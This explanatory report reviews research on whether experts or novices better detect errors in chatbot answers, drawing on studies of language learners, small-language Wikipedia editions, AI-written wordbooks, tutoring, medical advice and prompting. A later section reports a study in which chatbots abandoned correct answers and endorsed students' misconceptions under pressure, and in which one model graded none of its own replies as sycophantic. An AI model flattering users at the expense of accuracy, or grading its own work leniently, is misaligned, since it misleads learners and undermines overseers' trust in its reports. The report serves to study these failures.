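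These students suspected an error with good reason, but gave in because they had only their memory of past essays to check the program against. A dictionary with a few example sentences might have settled the question.

Students acted on suggested corrections most often and spent the least time on them, about 16 seconds each. Chatbots usually give feedback as corrections, and often rewrite the whole text. A ready-made correction is easy to accept whether it is right or wrong. When the program only marked a word, the students had to think of an alternative themselves. Even when the program was right to mark the word, only 38% of their changes were improvements.

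Ranalli had found a similar benefit from specific feedback in an experiment with 82 learners of English in two consecutive university writing courses. The students had to correct errors using feedback whose accuracy and level of detail the researcher controlled. They corrected errors more successfully with specific comments than with general ones, and found the specific comments clearer and less tiring. If feedback hid the correction to make learners think, many would therefore fail to find it.

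Students in the higher course did not differ significantly from those in the lower one in most of Ranalli's analyses. The courses were consecutive, so they may be too close in level to show what proficiency contributes. A 2020 study by Koltovskaia, which Liu and Yu summarise, compared two learners who used Grammarly. The stronger one drew on existing knowledge and searched the internet to test the program's comments, while the weaker one was overwhelmed and accepted them blindly. Two people can't establish a general pattern, but the case shows how proficiency might help, because the stronger learner knew enough to form a question that a search could answer.

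Weaker learners sometimes accept too little AI feedback. In *AI Feedback to L2 Writers*, a review of research, Hyland (2026) notes that people who are less confident with digital tools may accept suggestions uncritically or ignore useful ones. Both habits come from being unable to tell good suggestions from bad.

### Languages with few readers

When a Spanish textbook contains a mistake, someone who knows better will probably read it before long. Languages with few speakers have fewer such readers. Suppose each competent reader of an encyclopedia article has a one-in-ten chance of correcting a particular mistake. With 50 readers, the mistake has a 99.5% chance of being corrected, but with two the chance is 19%.

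Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but perhaps only one or two Greenlanders have ever contributed to the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia. People who did not speak the language published nearly all the articles. Kenneth Wehr, who teaches Greenlandic in Denmark and looked after the edition, noticed that more and more articles seemed to be machine-translated. Some of the text was nonsense, and for a long time Wehr was almost the only person working on the edition who could recognise it.

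Other small editions have similar problems. Volunteers for four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. The magazine also estimated that, in the edition in Inuktitut, a related language spoken in Canada, more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages. These figures show how much text nobody has checked rather than how many errors it contains, because an uncorrected translation can still be accurate.

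Large communities of editors can respond to the same problem. *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, March 2026) quotes a 404 Media report that Wikipedia editors had restricted a number of people whom an organisation paid to translate articles with AI. The editors had found false statements in the translations that were not in the original articles. They could find them because they could read the translations and compare them with the originals.

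The direction of translation matters too. Polar Journal reports that Jens Thorin was impressed by how well AI rendered long sentences in Danish but found most of the faults in translations into Greenlandic. An outsider who uses AI to read Greenlandic may therefore get a better result than one who uses it to write Greenlandic, and other learners see only the writer's mistakes.

Those mistakes can also end up back in the chatbots' training data. Developers train language models heavily on Wikipedia, and AI-written text is now entering its smaller editions, as DW reports. In a language with little other text online, a few hundred bad articles could make up a noticeable part of what a model learns from. A learner who then checked the chatbot against Wikipedia might find that the two agreed, because the mistake had passed from one to the other.

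#### Wordbooks that nobody could vouch for

Books are not always safer than chatbots. In *AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence*, Arppe (2024), a linguist at the University of Alberta, examined a suspected AI-written wordbook of Plains Cree, an Indigenous language of Canada. The book belonged to a series sold on Amazon that also covered languages such as Kannada and Sanskrit.

The book gave entirely wrong meanings for five of the first eight verbs, loosely related meanings for two, and a more or less correct meaning for only one. Three of the first seven nouns were entirely wrong. The book translated *amisk*, "beaver", as "time", and *êkwa*, "and", as "thing". It gave *miyo*, which means "good" or "well", as the verb "do". The example sentences contained some real Cree words but did not follow Cree grammar.

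A beginner would have trouble noticing any of this, because most of the entries were real Cree words or looked like them, and a few were right, such as *nâpêw* for "man". Someone who tested the book on the one word they knew might well conclude that it was reliable. Sometimes, though, the English showed that something was wrong. The translation of one example sentence repeated "if you embrace it" three times, which any English speaker can recognise as a fault.

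Arppe did not know how the publisher had made the book, but got similar results from the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o mini. When Arppe asked twice for the ten most common Cree verbs, ChatGPT translated *pākwāhk* as "to run" in one list and "to play" in the other. It translated *mīcisow*, which means that someone is having a meal, as "to eat" in both lists, but as "good" when Arppe asked for adjectives.

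A learner who knew no Cree could have found these contradictions by asking the same question again. But an answer that stayed the same could still be wrong. Both lists gave "to speak" as the meaning of *nōhkom*, which means "my grandmother".

A chatbot may also give an answer that fits a learner's false assumption about the language. One volume of the series was a collection of Plains Cree adjectives, but according to APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book*, a reviewer on Amazon objected that Cree doesn't really have adjectives. When Arppe asked ChatGPT for ten Plains Cree adjectives, it supplied ten, with example sentences, and did not mention this problem.

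GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model in 2024. The best models of late 2026 would very probably do better, but their scores on broad language tests don't show how much better they are at Cree.

People who know a language can also be fooled at first. Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic coordinates work on Anishinaabemowin, another Indigenous language, for the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario and collects books about it. Anishinabek News' *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern* reports that McLeod-Shabogesic bought one on Amazon that was attractively laid out and probably looked like a great resource at first glance, but was full of inaccurate translations. McLeod-Shabogesic had to read the book to find this out, and a beginner could have read all of it without noticing. Academica's *How AI impacts Indigenous language learning resources, intellectual property* reports the same problem for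 Plains Cree, Inuktitut and Yurok.

Learners could have spotted some of the warning signs without knowing any Cree. APTN News, a Canadian Indigenous broadcaster, found no trace of the supposed author of the Plains Cree adjectives book, and a search for the book's ISBN returned no results. Learners would have found out more from these two checks than from studying the entries. Nobody has established that AI wrote the book, but Amazon removed it after APTN got in touch.

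Speakers of small languages are also building their own tools. Baker (2026) reported in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* that developers across the Inuit homeland in Canada were still working on Inuktitut language technology with their communities. They want the communities to own it, partly as a defence against malicious uses of AI. Such tools will still make mistakes, but the people in charge of them will be able to read the output.

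## How much does subject knowledge help in finding errors?

Subject knowledge helps people find errors, mostly when it covers the exact point that is wrong. In the closest comparison of experts and novices, trained tutors rejected about 30% of an AI's wrong judgements and lay people rejected about 20%, but the tutors also rejected more of its correct judgements. People with teaching experience who checked an AI's ratings one by one caught 44% of the errors planted by researchers. Knowing how chatbots work may help someone weigh an answer they already doubt, but there is little evidence that it can replace subject knowledge.

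### What an expert can draw on

The AA-Omniscience question about coal coke shows how an expert might catch a wrong answer. The right heating value is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, and the wrong answer was 28.0. A fuel engineer may remember the right figure. An engineer who has forgotten it could still reject 28.0, because pure carbon gives about 28.2 and coke also contains ash, which doesn't burn. Engineers also know where such figures tend to go wrong. For example, confusing short tons with metric tonnes causes an error of about 10%. They also know which official table to check.

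Experts, like novices, use chatbots to fill gaps in their knowledge, so they often won't already know the answer. Their sense of what is plausible is probably more useful than recall, because it works as they read, before they have decided to check anything. A novice needs some other reason to be suspicious.

Experts check some parts of an answer more carefully than others. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes the tests that specialists devised for systems that answer questions about scholarly papers. One specialist, for instance, went back to the paper to see whether the system had referred to the correct sections. But when the answers came with full citations, only one expert in ten set out to check them. The others found wrong citations by accident, if at all. Invented references are among the best-known faults of language models, so these experts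 seem to have concentrated on the faults their own field had taught them to look for.

In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT. Most said they could assess its accuracy on subjects they knew, while others relied on outside checks. The interviews show when people feel able to judge answers, but not how well they judge them, because people are unaware of the errors they miss.

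### Tutors and lay people with the same advice

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the same AI advice to 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people recruited online. (This is a different Chen from the one who ran the vocabulary experiment.) Participants read messages in which a tutor praised a student for solving a maths problem, then decided whether the praise was effective. By the study's standard, effective praise names something specific the student did and credits effort instead of talent, so "good job" doesn't meet it. Everyone began with the same short training module on this standard.

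An early version of GPT-4, from 2023, gave a verdict on each message. The researchers chose the messages so that the AI got four in every 20 wrong. Participants did one round without the AI and four with it. In three of the rounds with the AI, it also explained its verdicts, with written reasons, highlighted words or both.

The table shows the results. The figures with the AI are averages of the four rounds, calculated from the published scores.

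| | Tutors | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct with the AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Wrong verdicts rejected | 30% | 20% |
| Right verdicts rejected | 18% | 11% |

The tutors caught more of the AI's errors than the lay people did but were less accurate overall, because they also overruled it more often when it was right. Neither group did as well as the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time. Of the AI verdicts the tutors followed, about 17.5% were wrong, compared with 18.2% for the lay people. Both figures are close to the AI's overall error rate of 20%, so neither group was good at telling which verdicts to follow.

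With each group's rejection rates unchanged, the tutors would have scored higher than the lay people only if the AI had been much less accurate, wrong more than about 42% of the time.

However, it is doubtful whether the experiment compared experts with novices. Without the AI, the tutors judged the messages no better than the lay people, who had just learned the standard from the training module. The tutors were also younger, with an average age of 22, compared with 39 for the lay people. The tutors may have been more confident in their own judgement, which would make them readier to overrule the AI but not much better at choosing when to do so.

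Training didn't protect the tutors from bad advice either. On the messages that the AI misjudged, the tutors were right 48% of the time when they worked alone but only 30% after seeing its verdict, a drop of more than a third. The lay people's accuracy on these messages fell by more than half, from 46% to 20%.

When the AI gave only written reasons for its verdict, tutors followed it in 75% of the cases where it was wrong and lay people in 80%, which was not a significant difference. Chatbots usually give written reasons too, so the tutors' small advantage might shrink further in ordinary use. The AI's first five verdicts in each round were always right, which encouraged participants to trust it.

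### Searching without background knowledge

The gap between experts and novices is much larger in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that researchers at New York University and Anthropic published in 2023. GPQA tests how well people answer questions rather than how well they check a chatbot, but looking up an answer to check it is much the same task. According to Artificial Analysis, experts scored 65% on questions in their own field and skilled non-experts scored 34%. The experts' score rises to 74% if clear mistakes discovered later aren't counted against them, according to labindex, a directory of AI tests.

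Every question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, the non-experts knew or found the answer to only about 12% of the questions, and the experts to about 53%.

The non-experts could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. They were also highly educated, but in other fields, so they probably didn't fail for lack of effort or intelligence. Someone who doesn't know that a reaction has a name can't search for the name. Even with the right search terms, they would have to recognise which page applies and understand it. An organic chemist can do all this in a few minutes for a question about organic chemistry, but may do no better than other non-experts on a question about quantum mechanics.

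GPQA's questions were written to resist a web search, so the gap between experts and non-experts is wider than it would be for most things people ask a chatbot. Searching does help with some false answers. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), an online experiment with 560 people, found that participants rated false AI-written content as less accurate when they had search results to compare it with, whether the results came with the content or participants searched for themselves. Almost any reader can check a plain factual claim against a single web page, but answering a graduate-level question may require reading several pages and understanding how they fit together.

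Telling novices what to look up doesn't necessarily make them as good as experts at finding errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025) asked people to judge a language model's answers to complex specialist questions. Some also received AI-written research guidelines listing questions to investigate. The guidelines did not improve their judgements, and in the first round of the study, participants who had them did worse than those without. Participants in the second round were allowed to spend more than 20 minutes on their research, but few did.

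The guidelines may have been at fault. Experts who reviewed them thought that only half of the questions marked high priority, and about 40% of all the questions, were likely to send a non-expert in a useful direction. Unlike the experts, the participants presumably could not tell which questions were useful, so they would have spent some of their 20 minutes on the wrong ones.

#### When the model knows more than the expert

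Models have since overtaken the experts on these questions. Experts scored 81.3% on the 198 hardest, according to labindex. In Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), which covers the same 198 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led in September with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20%.

When a model is more accurate than an expert, the expert's disagreement is weaker evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose the model gets 95% of questions right, the expert gets 81% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the expert would be right on about 4% of the questions, and only the model on about 18%. An expert who overruled the model every time they disagreed would therefore mostly replace right answers with wrong ones. In reality, hard questions are probably hard for both, so the expert would be right even less often when the model is wrong.

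When experts disagree with the model, they can do better by following its reasoning, finding the step they object to and looking it up. The non-experts in GPQA would have struggled to do this. Labindex reports that the research group Epoch AI estimates about 8% of GPQA's questions may be invalid, so some of the model's last few "errors" may be right answers.

GPQA also favours the models because it tests well-documented science, where they are strongest. Claude Fable 5.1 still gets 22% of the questions wrong on AA-Omniscience, which tests obscure facts, and a specialist who knows one of those facts can correct the model when it gets that fact wrong.

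### Checking an AI's ratings one by one

The tutors in Chen's experiment had to make a decision, and the AI's verdict was only one thing to consider. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked people to assess the AI's output itself. The EduPanel system runs on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and rates teaching videos. They recruited 12 people from universities in Taiwan, all with a degree and some teaching experience. Each person rated 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy, visual design and pacing.

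The raters first scored the videos alone. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, marked how far they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores. The instructions warned them that EduPanel could be wrong and told them to verify its scores. They did not know that the researchers had changed some of the scores by at least two points.

The raters disagreed with the planted scores 44% of the time and with EduPanel's correct scores 10% of the time. They caught 29% of the errors when the score was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. On a scale from 1 to 5, a four-point error turns the best possible score into the worst or the other way round, so it is surprising that people who had already watched and rated the video missed 45% of these.

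The raters revised only 21% of their own scores where EduPanel had a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise bad output without acting on it. But a rater who spots a planted error has no reason to act, because their own score is already on record and may well be better. Of the 312 scores that planted errors could have affected, only about 11 moved towards the wrong value.

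Wrong advice did more harm in the tutoring experiment, where people saw the AI's verdict before giving their own. Scoring first may have protected the EduPanel raters, although the two tasks are too different to be sure. The raters did take some account of the system. On outputs the researchers had not altered, their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw EduPanel's scores, though some of this improvement could be due to thinking about the same videos twice.

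The figure of 44% also depends on what counts as an error. One researcher set the correct scores after reading both the raters' comments and the AI's, and the raters agreed only moderately with one another. Some of the "missed" errors may have been differences of opinion. The researchers had also removed planted errors that people could detect only with knowledge from outside the video, so the figure mostly reflects judgement about teaching rather than knowledge of physics or biology.

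The next table applies the rates from these experiments to 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. It includes the engineering students whom Deutsch and Oca tested on mechanics and electricity.

| Group | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Errors accepted (of 50) | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people judging praise | 20% | 11% | 40 | 4.5% |
| Tutors judging praise | 30% | 18% | 35 | 4.3% |
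| People with teaching experience judging video ratings | 44% | 10% | 28 | 3.2% |
| Engineering students judging solutions | 92% | 21% | 4 | 0.5% |

The engineering students had the least professional experience of the three trained groups but filtered the answers best. They had studied the material behind the problems and could rework a problem to compare the results. A rater who thinks a video deserves a 4 for pacing cannot check that score by calculation. Expertise therefore seems to help most in subjects where answers can be tested.

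The comparison is rough because errors were more common in all these experiments. People who saw an error in only one of every 20 answers would probably check less carefully and catch fewer.

### Gaps in what experts know

One of the biology videos that Dong and colleagues used was about meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The narration said that DNA replicates in prophase I, when the division is already under way, but cells copy their DNA before it begins. EduPanel flagged the error. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

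The raters knew something about teaching but were novices in cell biology, so having 12 of them did not help. They scored factual accuracy on the same form, and in the same way, as pacing. People can easily go beyond their expertise like this without noticing. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a tax rule knows that it is not a medical question, but a cardiologist who asks about a skin condition may feel more confident than they should.

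People can have gaps in their knowledge even of a subject they know and like. *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination*, a 2026 study from Radboud University in the Netherlands, tested people who had passed a quiz on *The Lord of the Rings*. Most still missed false statements about it. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent system that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave right answers.

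A reader can know a story well enough to pass a quiz on it and still not know the detail that a false statement gets wrong. Someone who remembers who carried the Ring to Mordor may have no idea which of two minor kings came first, and is a novice on that question. Readers may also have known the detail but not used it, because the fluent wording gave them no reason to stop and think.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, from Penn State University, that a chatbot's conversational style increased people's trust in it even when its information was what the researchers called "ridiculously wrong". People shouldn't need special knowledge to reject a ridiculous claim, so style can evidently keep them from using knowledge they already have. People in Shaw and Nave's research likewise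 accepted wrong answers to puzzles that many could have solved alone.

Both explanations may apply to the same reader. Either way, a high score on a general test of a subject is weak evidence that someone will catch a particular error in that subject. High proficiency helped more clearly in the museum experiment with Spanish messages, perhaps because someone who reads a language well uses nearly all of that knowledge in every sentence.

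### Can AI literacy replace subject knowledge?

AI literacy (knowing how AI systems work and fail, and being skilled at using them) can partly make up for a lack of subject knowledge. Someone who knows that chatbots are unreliable on obscure figures has a reason to look up the heating value of coke. But they still can't tell just by reading whether 28.0 or 24.8 is correct, and they may not know which table to trust.

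Knowing that chatbots make things up is common, but it doesn't seem to be enough to find errors. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 82% of participants were familiar with hallucinations and 68% said they had encountered one. When those who had encountered one were asked how they recognised it, 58% mentioned the poor quality of the content and 5% mentioned intuition and common sense. One participant wrote that the answers were "inconsistent or simply wrong". Readers can spot an inconsistency without knowing the subject, but they need to know something about it to see that an answer is wrong.

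These people could describe only the errors they had noticed. Another 14% were unsure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination, which is perhaps the most accurate answer people can give if they ask chatbots about unfamiliar subjects.

People who lack subject knowledge may base their trust on the topic instead of the answer. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. They rated correct answers slightly higher than wrong ones, but correctness explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings, about as much as the topic did. Participants rated medical answers lower than the others, which may reflect sensible caution but doesn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

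The strongest evidence that AI literacy helps comes from *The Decision to Verify*, in which people who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong. But nobody was assigned to learn about chatbots, so those who knew more may also have been better educated or better at searching, and either could explain their results.

People who use chatbots often are not reliably better at finding errors. In the statistics experiment by Li and colleagues, more experienced users reported more errors, but among the engineering students, frequent users did worse. Someone can learn from experience that chatbots make errors without learning to recognise them.

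People who have studied the usual signs of a hallucination might also become overconfident if they take the absence of those signs as proof that an answer is right. There is better evidence that using a chatbot makes people overconfident than that AI literacy does. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who could consult the chatbot solved about five percentage points more of the puzzles than people who couldn't, but their confidence was nearly 12 points higher. They were already overconfident, and the chatbot widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy.

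AI literacy may be most useful to people who already know the subject. A fuel engineer who also knows that chatbots guess at obscure figures has a reason to doubt the figure of 28.0 and can show that it is wrong. The specialists who tested answers about scholarly papers knew enough to recognise a wrong citation, and most of them would have needed only the habit of checking.

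## Do experts get better answers from the same chatbot?

Experts can get better answers from the same chatbot because they know what to put in the question. In one test, GPT-4o found four of 18 unsuitable terms in students' sentences when researchers asked it only to correct the sentences, and 17 when the request also named the subject and asked for scientific language. The advantage seems to be smaller with stronger models, which can often infer the context. Few studies have compared real experts and novices asking about the same thing, so most of the evidence comes from questions that researchers wrote.

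A learner of French who wants to write "I actually live in Lyon" might ask a chatbot where to put *actuellement*, which looks like "actually" but means "currently". A chatbot that just answers the question will supply *J'habite actuellement à Lyon*, which is correct French but means "I currently live in Lyon".

A French teacher would not start from that false assumption. The teacher would also give the context, perhaps that the sentence corrects a colleague who thinks the writer lives in Paris. If the chatbot then offered both *en fait* and *en réalité* without explaining how they differ, the teacher would notice and ask about the difference.

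### Naming the subject and the style

Šekrst and Kovačić (2026), in *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*, tested six models on 20 English sentences based on mistakes in biotechnology students' homework. Fifteen sentences contained a total of 39 ordinary grammar errors. The other five were grammatical but used everyday phrases where a biotechnologist would use technical terms, which is an error of register (the vocabulary and style expected in a particular setting or profession).

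The researchers told each model to act as an experienced teacher of specialist English, find all the errors in a sentence, correct them and explain the corrections. This basic request did not name the students' subject.

| Model | Grammar errors corrected | Unsuitable terms found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38 of 39 (97%) | 15 of 19 (79%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38 of 39 (97%) | 15 of 19 (79%) |
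| Gemini 3 Flash | 38 of 39 (97%) | 11 of 19 (58%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 39 of 39 (100%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 of 39 (97%) | 5 of 19 (26%) |
| GPT-4o | 38 of 39 (97%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |

GPT-5.2 has a lower total for terms because it gave no answer for one sentence. The models were almost equally good at grammar, so a student who tested each with a few grammar mistakes would have learned nothing about how well they handled terminology.

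In one sentence, the red colour of tomatoes came from "a fat-liking colored substance" in "the family of plant colors", which helps protect against "heart and blood vessel diseases". An instructor would want *lipophilic* or *fat-soluble*, *pigment*, *carotenoid family* and *cardiovascular diseases*. GPT-4o made small changes to the style but kept the everyday phrases. Claude Opus 4.6 replaced them with *fat-soluble*, *carotenoid pigment* and *cardiovascular diseases*, and explained why the originals did not suit scientific writing.

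GPT-4o's reply was a silent failure, even though it didn't have to contain anything false to be one. A student who gets a sentence back almost unchanged will assume it is ready to hand in. Looking up the words wouldn't help much, because "heart and blood vessel diseases" is correct English and would suit a health leaflet. It is wrong only for the intended setting, which the request left out.

Šekrst and Kovačić then tried a more specific request on the five sentences. They told the model that the student was taking a food science course and had just studied lycopene, the red pigment in tomatoes. They also asked it to use a scientific register and look for everyday language used in place of technical terms. GPT-4o's score rose from 4 of 18 terms to 17. The paper gives slightly different starting scores for GPT-4o in its two comparisons, but the improvement is large either way.

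GPT-5.2 also found 17 terms with the specific request. Adding extracts from textbooks and lectures raised its score to 18 with one setting but lowered it to 15 with three others. GPT-4o stayed at 17 with the extracts, so adding them did not reliably improve on a specific request.

Šekrst and Kovačić describe the specific request as a teacher's expertise in written form. This is only partly true, because students also know which course they are taking and what the last lesson covered. But the request also told the model to look for students' everyday phrases, which they may not know are a problem. The researchers added all these details at once, so the results can't show which helped most. No students wrote their own requests, though some would surely have asked for a scientific style. Any student can also paste in a good request that a teacher has already written.

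The test was also small, with all the terms coming from five sentences in one field. A model that accepted a whole sentence therefore missed several terms at once, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with two of the five. The scores count the unsuitable terms a model found but not its needless changes, which a request to look for everyday language might encourage. Newer models have since replaced all six.

Other research suggests that models often answer in the style of the question. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave 34 freely downloadable models almost 191,000 versions of real requests for help with writing, which varied in how fluent their English was. The models mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the requests, though not their misspellings, and gave substantially worse replies to the least fluent requests than to the most fluent ones. Learners who practise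 English by writing to a chatbot may therefore get poorer English back.

#### When naming the topic is not enough

Harder problems can require more detailed knowledge. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof Generation by LLM Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra on 40 tasks that required it to prove its answer to an automatic checker. The researchers wrote extra guidance like what three types of user might give.

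| Guidance | Tasks solved (of 40) |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| "Student": the general approach | 9 |
| "Engineer": practical advice on carrying out the proof | 14 |
| "Expert": how the problem was made and a strategy for solving it | 22 |

The student's guidance improved the model's choice of method. Its basic method was inadequate on 18 tasks, down from 24, but the number of tasks it failed despite having roughly the right method rose from 7 to 13.

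Real experts may contribute less than the expert's guidance did here, because they often don't know how a problem was made. The tasks were also proofs rather than reference questions. Still, a recent model solved more than twice as many tasks when the request contained detailed knowledge of the problem.

### Questions built on a false assumption

A question can contain a mistake that the person asking it doesn't know about. When Arppe asked ChatGPT for ten Plains Cree adjectives, it gave ten without warning that Cree doesn't really have adjectives.

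*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) examines how models respond to false assumptions about health, science and general knowledge. The researchers collected about 13,000 true, false and partly true claims and turned each into five requests. The first was a neutral question, the next two assumed with growing confidence that the claim was true, and the last two asked for an article supporting it.

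The researchers tested six models in December 2025, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when the models reasoned before answering, they failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. For the most strongly worded requests, the range was 37% to 70%. Reasoning raised the models' overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but it also made them take a side more often, so some of their wrong answers may have been more persuasive.

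Learners probably fare better than these averages suggest. Few ask for an article supporting their mistake, and the models agreed with false claims less often when the wording was milder. A language model wrote most of the requests, so they may differ from what people ask.

#### When a learner defends a misconception

A chatbot may correct a learner's misconception and then give way when the learner objects. This is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested for it with invented conversations about mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, economics and computer science. In each conversation, a student stated a misconception, received a reply and then pressed the chatbot to agree.

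The student pressured the chatbot in one of three ways: citing an authority ("my notes say I'm right"), asking it to spare their feelings, or defending the mistake with advanced terms that did not belong in the lesson. The table shows how often each model then accepted the misconception or gave a vague correction.

| Model | Authority | Feelings | Advanced terms | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16.8% | 18.1% | 7.7% | 14.2% |
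| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.3% | 8.9% | 17.9% | 14.0% |

The real rates may be higher. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies, and the researchers decided the cases where the two models disagreed. GPT-5.2 marked none of its own replies as sycophantic. The researchers also checked 98 replies that both models had passed, and found that ten should have failed. If the same share of all such replies should have failed, the overall rate would be about 23%.

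Experts are less likely to run into this problem because they rarely hold beginners' misconceptions. When they object to an answer, they are also more likely to be right, and the chatbot should then change its answer. A chatbot that changes its answers too easily therefore does less harm to experts.

None of the six subjects was a language. Sycophancy might be harder to detect in answers about usage, because a chatbot can truthfully say that usage varies even when the learner's phrase is wrong.

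### Leaving out the details that matter

A novice can also ask a reasonable question but leave out the fact that would change the answer. The best evidence comes from medicine, where doctors often have to draw such facts out of their patients. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run from Oxford between August and October 2024, in which 1,298 UK adults played patients.

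Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions the patient might have and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a web search or their own knowledge.

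When the researchers gave them the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in their own answers in fewer than 34.5% of cases. People without an assigned chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming one.

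The first loss, of about 26 percentage points on average, happened while participants described the case. The researchers read 30 conversations and found that 16 opened with incomplete information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the chatbot could usefully say.

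The chatbots also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

The second loss, of at least 34 points, happened after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%. This larger loss came from participants failing to recognise or use a good answer, so better questions alone would not have solved the problem.

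The trial did not include doctors using the same chatbots, so it can't show how much medical knowledge would have helped. Bean and colleagues cite another study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

Lack of medical knowledge may not explain all of the first loss either. When language models played the patients, they identified relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, better than the human participants but far below the 94.9% that models achieved when given the full scenario. Some information seems to get lost whenever a case is described through conversation.

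#### Tests with newer models

The models in the Oxford trial are now old, but Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues found a similar problem in July 2026 (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*). They tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases that began with short, vague messages. One patient wrote about vomiting and suggested food poisoning as the cause. Later messages revealed that the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can be life-threatening.

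Nine of the 12 first replies gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. Eight included at least three questions that could affect how urgent the case was. But none of the first replies to the vomiting patient included a question about long-term illness or regular medicines. A doctor with the same symptoms would probably have mentioned taking insulin at the start.

The researchers also used a simulated patient who gave medical details only in reply to questions. Diabetes came up in one of three conversations before the script revealed it. Telling the models to ask questions before giving advice did not help, since it then came up in none of three. Once the skipped insulin came up, all the models identified the danger.

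In another case, about a sore and swollen calf, the models always drew out the patient's recent long car journey, an important fact because it raised the risk of a blood clot. The study covered four cases, with one run for each model and set of instructions, so it can't show how often the models would miss such facts in everyday use.

### Do newer models close the gap?

Newer models could reduce the expert's advantage by working out the missing context or asking for it. Šekrst and Kovačić's results show that stronger models can work it out. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro found 15 of 19 unsuitable terms with the basic request, so a better request could have found at most four more. The leading models of late 2026 would probably do at least as well on the same sentences.

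However, a model can only infer what the text implies. A sentence about tomato pigment suggests food science, but it doesn't show whether the writer is preparing a laboratory report or a leaflet for patients. Replacing *heart and blood vessel diseases* with a technical term would improve the report but might make the leaflet harder to read.

*ExPerT* (2026) describes a system that estimates users' expertise from their wording and typing, then adjusts its replies. Its instructions for replying to novices call for clear explanations without unnecessary complexity. This could help someone who wants to understand lycopene, but it might give a student who needs to learn the technical vocabulary more of the everyday words they already use.

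Data on real use suggest that moderate knowledge of a field may provide most of the benefit of expertise. In a 2026 analysis of its coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic found that users who knew more about the field succeeded more often, but that experts did only modestly better than intermediate users. Programmers can test code by running it, so people asking reference questions may depend more on their own knowledge than programmers do.

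People who have used a chatbot for longer also tend to get better results. Anthropic's March 2026 report found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a 10% higher success rate, and their choice of tasks and country did not explain the difference. Early users may have been more skilled to begin with. But if practice explains the difference, some of experts' apparent advantage could come from knowing how to use the chatbot.

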